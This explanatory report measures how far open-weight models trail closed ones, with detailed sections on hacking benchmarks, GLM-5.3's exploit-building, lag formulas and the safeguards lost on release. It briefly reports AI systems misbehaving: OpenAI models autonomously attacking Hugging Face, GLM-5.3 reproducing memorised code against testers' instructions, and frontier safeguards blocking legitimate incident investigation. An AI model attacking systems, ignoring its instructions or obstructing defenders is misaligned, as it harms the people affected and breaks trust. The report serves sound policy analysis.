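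AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months. It had found a lag of six to ten months in unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence than the results on short tasks, because it has only a few such networks and because a model may stall for reasons unrelated to hacking, such as losing track of a long plan. The network also has no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that completes the attack might still fail against a well-protected company.

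The open-weight models were cheaper to use at their developers' advertised prices. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On those that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could run V4-Pro on the network about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but that helps only if some of the attempts succeed.

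AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" for defenders, but warns that its estimate covers closed models only up to February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 after four months, but that could not show how long the next open-weight model would need to match Mythos Preview.

### How far behind GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were

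American tests that summer showed how large the remaining gap was. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards agency, rates models on a scale like the one used for chess players. In its basic form, the scale works like this:

odds of solving a task = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. A model rated 400 points above the difficulty has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91 percent chance. Because the ratings combine many tests, CAISI can find an older model with about the same rating as a new one.

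CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates GLM-5.2's hacking ability as about the same as Opus 4.6's, consistent with the results of AISI's short tasks. But in the same report, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The gap was smaller on a set of hard security puzzles, where they scored 65.6 and 39.3 percent respectively. GPT-5.5 beat both on the puzzles with 70.5 percent, so Mythos Preview's lead was mainly in building exploits.

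Kimi K3 narrowed the gap a little in July, although it fell well short of the best American models on AISI's simulated network (see the first section). UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment, reports that K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. The benchmark gives partial credit for 16 kinds of progress, from triggering a program's flaw to taking full control of the program. K3 earned its points for less advanced steps and took full control on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so on an average of 20.

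The private testing firm Irregular found a similar pattern. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes K3 as much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks, but K3 had no verified successes on the firm's hardest set of tasks.

Tests from the summer of 2026 suggest that Uren (2026) was premature in arguing that June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that freely available models had closed the gap with Mythos Preview. The best open-weight model at the time scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on exploits, and its successor in July couldn't complete one.

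### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

On Friday 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company used the time to test and strengthen its safeguards and gave selected security firms early access. Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights were public, it would lose control over how people changed or used the model.

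OpenAI and Anthropic had also limited access to their best hacking models, but without setting a date for releasing the weights. Two weeks is enough time to check a model for obvious problems, and perhaps for a few partners to scan their own code, but it is very little time for everyone else to fix their software. Z.ai then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026).

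In *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model's page on Hugging Face, Z.ai says that the model started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from later training. Z.ai calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, which makes the ability sound less accidental. Hacking is well suited to this kind of training because software can check whether an exploit works, just as DeepSeek's software could check R1's answers to mathematics problems.

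Z.ai published these scores. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws. ExploitGym has 869 exploit-building tasks, and the table shows how many each model completed within six hours.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 78.1% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 40.0% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
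| ExploitGym | 39 | 70 | 130 | 120 | 247 | 293 |

About two months after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, its successor, GLM-5.3, scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench and more than three times as high on ExploitGym. Japan's AI Safety Institute ran its own tests and also found that the model's ability to develop attack code had more than doubled, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

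Anthropic says in its safety report on Claude Fable 5 that the model's safeguards detect hacking requests and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8, so a customer gets roughly Opus 4.8's ability. Fable 5's score of 78 percent is nearly double that of Opus 4.8, so it probably comes from a test without those safeguards. If so, a person with no special access could get more help with exploits from GLM-5.3 than from Anthropic's public service, even though Anthropic had the stronger model.

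Users can download GLM-5.3, but its 753 billion weights are far too many for a home computer, so they need rented servers or a hosting company to run it. The need for servers would hardly stop a well-funded criminal group.

### Whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview

Anthropic ran the most direct comparison. In 410 attempts each at ExploitBench tasks, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit 50 times (12.2 percent) and Mythos Preview 56 times (13.7 percent), according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. This doesn't show that either model is better. Chance alone could produce a difference of about 4.6 percentage points even if all the attempts were independent, and repeated attempts at the same task are not fully independent.

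On a second, internal set of tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program 4 percent of the time, Mythos Preview did so 6 percent of the time, and Kimi K3 never did. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, adds that the set had 100 tasks and that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never took full control either. A difference of two successes in 100 is too small to show that Mythos Preview is better, but the complete failure of the older models suggests that GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview can do something those models could not.

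Anthropic sells closed models and has called for regulation of the most capable ones, so it benefits if an open-weight competitor looks dangerous. Other evidence supports its result, though. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2 percent that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. CAISI and Z.ai set up the benchmark differently, but GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent in CAISI's version and 24.4 percent in Z.ai's, so the set-up probably accounts for only a few points. CAISI also tested GLM-5.3 in September and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. That matches the gap between the release of Mythos Preview in April and GLM-5.3 in August.

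Much of the evidence comes from a single benchmark that covers one part of one browser. All 41 flaws in the benchmark are public, so a model's training data may have included information about some of them. The Straits Times reports that in separate tests, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after testers had told it not to.

GLM-5.3 did less well at complete attacks on networks. It finished three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra finished nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Neither result shows how Mythos Preview would have done.

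By December 2026, one open-weight model, GLM-5.3, appears to have roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, the ability that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. Nobody had shown that an open-weight model matched it at hacking overall, and Epoch AI's index suggests that GLM-5.3 did not. Moonshot has since released the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro, but neither government institute appears to have published a hacking test of it.

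By the narrower standard, defenders had a little under five months to prepare, from 7 April to late August. Only members of Project Glasswing could use Mythos Preview from the start of that period. Everyone else had to rely on weaker models and whatever repairs those members produced.

### Why the estimates differ

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's October estimate for the same model that CAISI had placed four months behind a few weeks earlier.

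| Tester and month, 2026 | Open-weight model | What the estimate covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Overall hacking ability | About 4 months |
| CAISI, September | GLM-5.3 | Overall hacking ability | About 4 months |
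| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Overall hacking ability | 6–7 months |

Part of the variation comes from the length of the tasks. AISI's two results for GLM-5.2 differ by almost three months because the model was better at short problems than at long attacks.

The measured gap between open-weight and frontier models also depends on the benchmark. On CyberGym, all six models in Z.ai's table score between 77 and 85 percent, and GLM-5.3 comes first. But on ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completes less than half as many tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol. A test on which most models do well no longer distinguishes good models from very good ones, so an average that includes many such tests makes open-weight models look closer to the frontier. Epoch AI says this also hid much of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 until harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out.

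The April jump probably explains much of the disagreement about GLM-5.3. If a tester finds the model just level with Mythos Preview, the lag is four months, from April to August. If another tester, using slightly different tests, finds it just below Mythos Preview, the best closed model it has matched may date from February, and the lag becomes six months. A small difference in score can therefore add two months to the estimate. This assumes that Epoch AI counts back from GLM-5.3's release; counting back from October would give a date much closer to Mythos Preview's.

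CAISI's estimates also leave out the closed models' outer safeguards. For someone who can't get past them, open-weight models may be much less far behind in practice, or even ahead, as the comparison of GLM-5.3 with Opus 4.8 suggests.

### Turning published fixes into attacks

Attackers can sometimes learn of a flaw from its repair. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can see a repair before the update that contains it reaches users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 used that delay to build working exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The exploits only required a victim to open a web page.

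A Russian news report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), adds that these were all the releases between 17 September and 26 October, and that the model took 12 to 48 hours on each. The exploits could read files on the user's computer.

The model succeeded on all six releases, but these were not independent tests, because each exploit also depended on the same unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered every time. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it, so the same approach might fail on the next release. The researchers also spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome and failed, although a better model might succeed.

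Even so, the result complicates Mozilla's optimism from April. Each repair protects the people who install it but, if the code is public, also gives attackers a clue about how to attack everyone who hasn't. If an attacker needs only a day or two to use that clue, software makers have to deliver updates faster, as the researchers recommend. The researchers also advise against publishing several repairs at once if an attacker could combine the flaws they fix.

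Exploiting older flaws costs even less. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, built an exploit from two known Chrome flaws in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. Anyone who had not updated Chrome since the flaws were fixed would have been at risk.

### Defenders with open-weight models

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a tool for defenders, and Axios reports that the company offers to scan the code of open-source projects. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in Linux and in widely used Apache and VMware software. That is well below Glasswing's 10,000, but the two totals come from different searches, and neither shows how many flaws have been fixed.

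The clearest example of defensive use came in July 2026, before GLM-5.3, when OpenAI models autonomously tried to break into Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to use American frontier models to investigate the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says that Hugging Face fended off the attack with considerable effort, while Axios calls it a breach, so it isn't clear how far the attack got.

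An investigator has to study malicious code and the traces of an attack, and a model's safeguards can easily mistake this work for preparing an attack. The non-profit SaferAI had criticized GLM-5.2 for refusing none of the offensive hacking tasks in its evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The same lack of refusals made the model useful to Hugging Face. A company can also run an open-weight model on its own machines, so it doesn't have to send records of a break-in to an outside developer.

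This doesn't prove that defenders gain more than attackers from open-weight models. Axios reports that the security firm Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government that August. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer another remedy for Hugging Face's difficulty by letting organizations register for access to their most capable hacking models. But a company has to register before it needs the help, and many smaller companies will first think of registering during an attack.

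## How long replication takes, and why

In the seven cases, outsiders took from about four months to more than a decade to match a closed system. GPT-2 and GPT-3 have separate rows here because GPT-3 took far longer to match.

| Closed system | First open match | Lag | Route | What stayed unmatched or untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson, February 2011 | Qwen2.5, September 2024, or an older model nobody has tested | At most 13 years 7 months | A general language model, not a rebuild | Judging when to answer |
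| AlphaGo, March 2016 | ELF OpenGo, May 2018 | 26 months (6½ after the AlphaGo Zero paper) | Rebuilt from the published method | A direct match against DeepMind's program |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 months | Rebuilt from the paper and another project's code | Nothing important, as far as tests show |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | BLOOM, July 2022, in size; LLaMA, February 2023, in usefulness | 26 or 33 months | Separate training runs using shared methods | BLOOM was much weaker in practice |
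| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 20 months | Separate training run | OpenAI's newer GPT-4o |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Chai-1 and Boltz-1, autumn 2024; on antibodies, mid-2026 | 4–6 months; about 2 years on antibodies | Rebuilt from the paper and public data | The private successor, IsoDDE, on drug molecules |
| o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 130 days | Separate development from published research | Factual knowledge |
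| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Under 5 months | Separate development | Attacks on whole networks |

The release dates are certain, but it is harder to say when an open system first matched a closed one. The evidence is strongest for Go, where the comparison was play against top professionals, and for GPT-2, where it was standard text-prediction tests. R1's 130-day lag applies to mathematics and contest programming, and the lag is longer on the broader score that Cloutier and colleagues use. The Mythos match depends heavily on one benchmark.

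The replication date for ChatGPT is the least reliable. It comes from the same analysis, in which Llama 3.1 405B scored 86 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a close relative of the first ChatGPT model, scored 75.7. The gap is wide enough that a weaker open model could have matched GPT-3.5 Turbo earlier. On an index from Epoch AI, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B was already ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo in June 2024, by 125.5 points to 119.6.

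### The lag formula

For a recent language model, the lag is a subtraction:

lag = date the open weights came out − first date a public closed model reached the same score

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this to Kimi K3.1 Pro. It uses the Progress Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had been the first closed model to reach that level, on 1 September.

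4 November − 1 September = 64 days

Raschka also gives a figure for the day he wrote:

3 December − 1 September = 93 days

K3.1 Pro had not got worse, but another 29 days had passed without a better open model, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 368. This second kind of figure grows by a day every day and drops when someone releases a stronger open model. If open developers released a new best model every three months, each two months behind at release, the figure would climb from two months to five before each drop. It would average three and a half months, even though every model was only two months behind when it came out.

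The formula can also make an open model look closer than it is when its score falls between those of two closed models. An invented example:

Closed models score 80 in January and 90 in July, and an open model scores 85 in August. Closed models first reached 85 in July, so the lag at 85 is one month. If no open model had reached 80 before August, the lag at 80 is seven months.

Closed models now come out often enough to limit this effect. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI or Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average in the period that began in 2025, compared with every 213 days in the years around ChatGPT's launch.

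### The main estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It plotted the best closed and best open scores over time and measured how many months the open line trailed the closed one. From January 2023 to October 2025 the average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The published headline rounds this to three months.

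Epoch AI used a different method in May 2026. For each day since January, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months. To test significance, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When it instead required the open model's own score to be higher, the average gap rose to six months.

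A rough check favours the longer figure. The average gap in that period was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the frontier takes about seven months to rise 8 points.

Mozilla's estimate uses time instead of test scores. METR rates a model by the length of task, in human working hours, that it completes half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to those ratings and finds a lag of about 4.4 months. It also finds that the task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the lag can be turned into a ratio:

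2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

When the best closed model can handle a ten-hour task, the best open model can therefore handle a task of just under six hours. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its technology chief described the report as partly advocacy, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. But Mozilla's result is close to Epoch AI's.

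Two other estimates differ more. *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies much the same formula as Raschka to another Artificial Analysis index, and puts GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. The analysis of 17 benchmarks described in the first section treats each test separately. It sets a series of thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and for each one measures how long after the first closed model an open model crossed it. This gives about 110 measurements, and the lag is much longer on private tests.

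| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Combined index, 2023 to 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Combined index, best open model on each day of 2026 | 4 months, or 6 with the stricter rule |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, 2026 | Combined index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
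| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Combined index, major releases since 2024 | 2–6 months at release |

### Public tests and private ones

A developer can raise its score on a public test by training on the test's questions or, as Cloutier and colleagues point out, by building practice tasks that closely resemble them. Closed developers can do this too, but if open developers do it more, public tests will understate the gap. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its own four-month figure may be too low.

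The figure of eight to ten months from private tests has errors in the other direction. Faulty hosting can lower open models' scores, and some "private" tests are not entirely private. OpenAI has had access to part of one mathematics test, and two sets of abstract puzzles pass through the closed companies' services whenever someone tests their models. If closed models gained from that, they crossed some thresholds too early, and the measured lag is too long. Testers also try more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky early score.

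The true gap on unfamiliar work probably lies between the two figures, and some narrow tests suggest the same. Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and six to seven months behind at hacking. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on a chess-style rating of expert office work. On the usual scale, a lead of that size means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63 percent of the time. K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own tests of programming, research and office tasks, but they still use Fable 5 for their daily work.

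### Models that companies have not released

All these estimates count from a closed model's public release, but the company has the model before then. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. An outsider who matched GPT-4 a year after its release was therefore about 19 months behind what OpenAI had built. The gap between training and release may have shortened since. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as Cloutier and colleagues suppose for the sake of argument, it waited 114 days before launching Fable 5 in June.

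The measured lag depends on whether it is counted from a model's limited release or its general release. Raschka puts Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 175 days behind at its release on 1 December, counting from the release of Fable 5, which it matched. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which was limited to selected partners, 63 days before Fable 5. If Mythos Preview was already as good as Fable 5, Ergo was 238 days behind what those partners could use.

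Open developers also hold finished models before release, which cancels out some of the hidden time, but the two weeks Z.ai held GLM-5.3 is short compared with 114 or 218 days. When a company keeps its best model entirely private, there is no release date to count from.

### The choice of index

Llama 3.1 405B shows how much depends on the index. Meta released it on 23 July 2024.

- Raschka's figures put it 71 days behind, which counts back to the release of GPT-4o.
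- Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis rates it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model and only 33 days old.
- Cloutier and colleagues score it at 86 and GPT-4o at 95.5, so by their measure it had passed GPT-3.5 Turbo but not GPT-4o. They found no open match for GPT-4o until DeepSeek-V3 that December.

The third index gives equal weight to four tests, which cover arithmetic problems, short programs, trivia and general knowledge. Epoch AI's index combines far more tests and allows for statistical error. A model that is strong in some subjects and weak in others will rank differently on the two indexes, though neither is wrong.

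The tests behind an index can also change while its name stays the same. Artificial Analysis had Kimi K3 three points behind Fable 5 in July 2026, and Mozilla recorded a two-point gap on 1 September. Tom's Hardware reports that later that month, after Artificial Analysis changed its set of tests, K3 scored 44 and the newly released Fable 5.1 scored 53. Part of the nine-point gap comes from comparing K3 with a newer model, and part may come from the new tests. Raschka chose the Progress Index to avoid this problem.

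### Whether the gap is narrowing

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three periods and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. They argue that this time halves with each generation of models.

| Period | Closed model | Open match | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early growth | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 20 months |
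| Reasoning | o1-preview | R1, May 2025 update | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

The downward trend is convincing, but three periods are too few to establish a rule, and the analysts chose the periods and the starting models in hindsight. Epoch AI finds that an open model, DeepSeek-V2, caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months. If the series started with GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo, it would still fall, but the first drop would be much smaller.

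Since 2024 the evidence has conflicted. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and later fell to between 2 and 3.5. The analysis of 17 benchmarks finds that the lag was at its smallest around R1, in January 2025, and has grown since. DeepSeek released those two models less than a month apart, so a trend that begins with one goes down and a trend that begins with the other goes up. Epoch AI's move from three months to four is well within the uncertainty of its first estimate, and it had changed its method. Raschka's lags for individual releases show no steady direction either:

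| Open model | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

Outsiders needed two years or more to match GPT-3 and now need months to match newer models. It's hard to say that the gap has narrowed further since mid-2024.

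Extending a trend line is riskier still. Dborin, in *Prediction*, looked at how far back open models' scores lay on the closed frontier and forecast that a frontier-level open model would arrive on 3 December 2026. That was the day on which Raschka found K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. Mozilla's trends have a similar implication, because it finds that open models' task length doubles every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5. If both trends continued, open models would draw level in about 11 months:

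log₂(1.74) / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11

But open developers have been fast partly because closed developers went first, an advantage they could not count on once they caught up.

### Downloading a model and running it

A lag ends, by the usual definition, when the weights become public. Most people still can't run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves. It has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot stores most of them in four bits, or half a byte, each:

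2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

According to SemiAnalysis, the actual file takes up 1.56 terabytes because Moonshot keeps some parts at higher precision. K3 uses only about 104 billion weights per token, but the selection changes from token to token, so a fast service has to keep all of the model's weights in memory.

vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of a widely used program for running models, says that K3 barely fits on one NVIDIA server with eight B300 chips. With the slightly older B200, it needs at least 16 chips. Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more. That seems to be advice for serving many customers quickly, since the cloud company Spheron got K3.1 Pro, whose file is the same size, running on a single eight-chip server. Even that is data-centre equipment.

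Mozilla's figures show how much capability is lost by using a smaller machine. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best open model that can run on a single server scored 10 points below the overall leader, and the best for a single processor scored 23 points below. In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, 27 percent named the cost of computing and other infrastructure as a major difficulty with open models, while only 17 percent cited performance. People without the equipment can pay a hosting company, but they then depend on that company's service, much as customers of a closed model do.

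For models that fit on a home computer, the best evidence is an August 2025 study by Epoch AI. It considered NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost less than $2,500, and estimated the largest model the card could hold:

memory = weights + stored results for the text so far + overhead

The card has 29.8 gibibytes of usable memory (a gibibyte is about 1.07 billion bytes). Epoch AI allowed 6.6 for the stored results and 2 for overhead, which leaves 21.2 for the weights. That is enough for about 40 billion weights at 0.54 bytes each, one seventieth as many as K3 has.

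Models of that size trailed the best closed models by 6 to 12 months:

| Test | Average lag on a gaming card |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 7.4 months |
| LMArena (people's preferences) | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI warns that developers of small models often tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The preference test, which has no fixed answers to train on, showed the longest lag. The memory estimate also assumes short texts of about 8,000 tokens. A reasoning model can easily write 20,000 tokens, which would raise the stored results to about 15 gibibytes and leave room for only about 25 billion weights. The study is more than a year old, so the lag may have changed.

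### Cheaper computing helps both sides

Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of falling training costs in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect lets more groups afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect lets every group, including the richest, reach a higher level for the same money. Heim and Pilz conclude in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that falling costs help large investors keep their lead even while older capabilities spread.

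A simple calculation shows how long a follower would wait if falling costs were its only help:

years behind = ln(leader's budget / follower's budget) / ln(yearly fall in cost)

The cost of training a model like GPT-2 fell about 1,100-fold in seven years, or 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget could afford to train the same model about 2.3 years later (ln 10 / ln 2.7). If both budgets grew at the same rate, the wait would be shorter, because the follower's budget would rise while the cost fell.

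Anthropic outspent Z.ai and MiniMax together by more than ten to one in 2025, yet Z.ai's models are only months behind. The comparison is loose, since much of Anthropic's computing goes to serving customers, and large models may get cheaper faster than small ones. Even so, falling costs alone are unlikely to explain such a short lag.

### Shared methods

Followers also get methods from other developers. A published method helps most when it is short and needs no private data, as with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaFold 3. IBM's papers on Watson, which left out years of tuning, helped imitators much less.

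Developers of closed language models rarely publish their methods, but Cloutier and colleagues find that rivals work out each major advance and reproduce it in their own models. Distillation makes these advances harder to keep secret.

Developers now also share the software for running models. Moonshot published code for one of the slowest parts of processing a long prompt with Kimi K3. Shikhar Mishra, an outside programmer, made it faster on an older NVIDIA chip. Within a day, vLLM's developers had checked his changes on newer chips and added them to vLLM, which anyone can use. Improvements like this shorten the time between a model's release and its wide use, though they don't make the model more capable.

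### Why rivals release their weights

A rival that catches up doesn't shorten the open lag unless it publishes the weights. Meta, for example, had released Llama 3.1 405B for download but offered Muse Spark, launched in April 2026, only as a service. In Epoch AI's May 2026 figures, Muse Spark scored 155.1, about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months older. Twelve days after Muse Spark's launch, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. By these central estimates, which have wide margins of error, Meta's decision to withhold the weights alone made the open lag that month about three months longer.

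Companies that publish have business reasons for doing so, such as selling chips in NVIDIA's case or attracting users to a less familiar brand, and they can become more selective about what they publish. Alibaba, whose Qwen models many of the replications used, offers some of its stronger recent models, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus, only as a service.

The current lag depends especially on Chinese companies. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model from any country was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind. If the Chinese developers had kept their weights private, the lag that day would have been nearly twice as long.

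### What happens if the leader stops

All the lags above come from a race in which the leader keeps moving. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long a follower would need to catch up if the leader halted. The paper is mainly about an agreement between two countries to pause AI development, but the same calculation applies to a closed developer and an open one.

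In the simple version, the follower advances in two ways. Its own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month. It also learns from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion, and this closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains. The symbols are:

- G₀, the gap in capability when the leader halts
- a, the capability the follower gains each month from its own research
- δ, the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month
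- u = δG₀ / a, which compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt
- T, the number of months until the follower catches up

After the halt, the gap G shrinks at the rate a + δG. Solving that equation gives

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower has caught up when this reaches zero, which happens at

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

To use the formula, one needs a value for δ, and the leader's lead in months supplies it. Before the halt, a follower that is just keeping pace advances by a + δG₀ a month, so the lead is G₀ / (a + δG₀) months. Dividing T by the lead removes δ:

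T / lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

Suppose the lead is six months and u is 4, so that diffusion supplies four fifths of the follower's progress. The ratio is 5 × ln 5 / 4 ≈ 2.01, and the follower needs about 12 months. If the initial gap is 100 points, it shrinks like this:

| Months after the halt | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 59 |
| 6 | 31 |
| 9 | 13 |
| 12 | About 0 |

The follower closes 41 points of the gap in the first three months and 12 or 13 in the last three, because it has less left to learn from the leader. By the end, it relies almost entirely on its own research.

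The answer depends heavily on u:

| u | Share of progress from diffusion | Time to close a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Almost none | 6 months |
| 1 | 50% | 8.3 months |
| 4 | 80% | 12.1 months |
| 16 | 94% | 18.1 months |

Nobody has measured u. Gan takes a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and works backwards to find the u that fits them. For a six-month lead, u is 3.9. The formula isn't evidence that a follower would need 12 months, because that figure was one of its inputs. It does show that if a follower gets much of its progress from the leader, a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead in months suggests.

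Epoch AI's guess about distillation provides a rough outside check. If copying made a follower's computing power four times as effective, and if progress rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, copying would double the follower's speed. Half its progress would then come from the leader, so u would be 1 and the catch-up time would be a little over eight months. Shared methods would increase the follower's speed further.

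The simple formula also holds the speed of the follower's research constant. In Gan's fuller version, this research speeds up as the follower gets more computing power and better models to help with it. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause. If both countries paused, a follower that secretly resumed at once would need 12 months to catch up. It would need 8.6 months if it resumed after one year and 5.7 months if it resumed after two, although the gap in capability would be the same.

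## Safeguards that must survive release

An open-weight model can be as capable as a closed one but reach the public with far fewer protections. A closed developer can monitor for misuse, refuse customers and quickly replace the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, the only protections certain to come with every copy are those built into the weights, and anyone can alter them.

### What a closed service can do

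| Protection | In a closed service | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on questions and answers | Separate software blocks dangerous requests and replies | Users can run the model without the filter |
| Monitoring | The developer can look for misuse by any customer | The developer can't see what people do with their copies |
| Identity checks and bans | The developer decides who gets an account | Nobody needs an account |
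| Patches | One change reaches every customer | People can keep using the old version |
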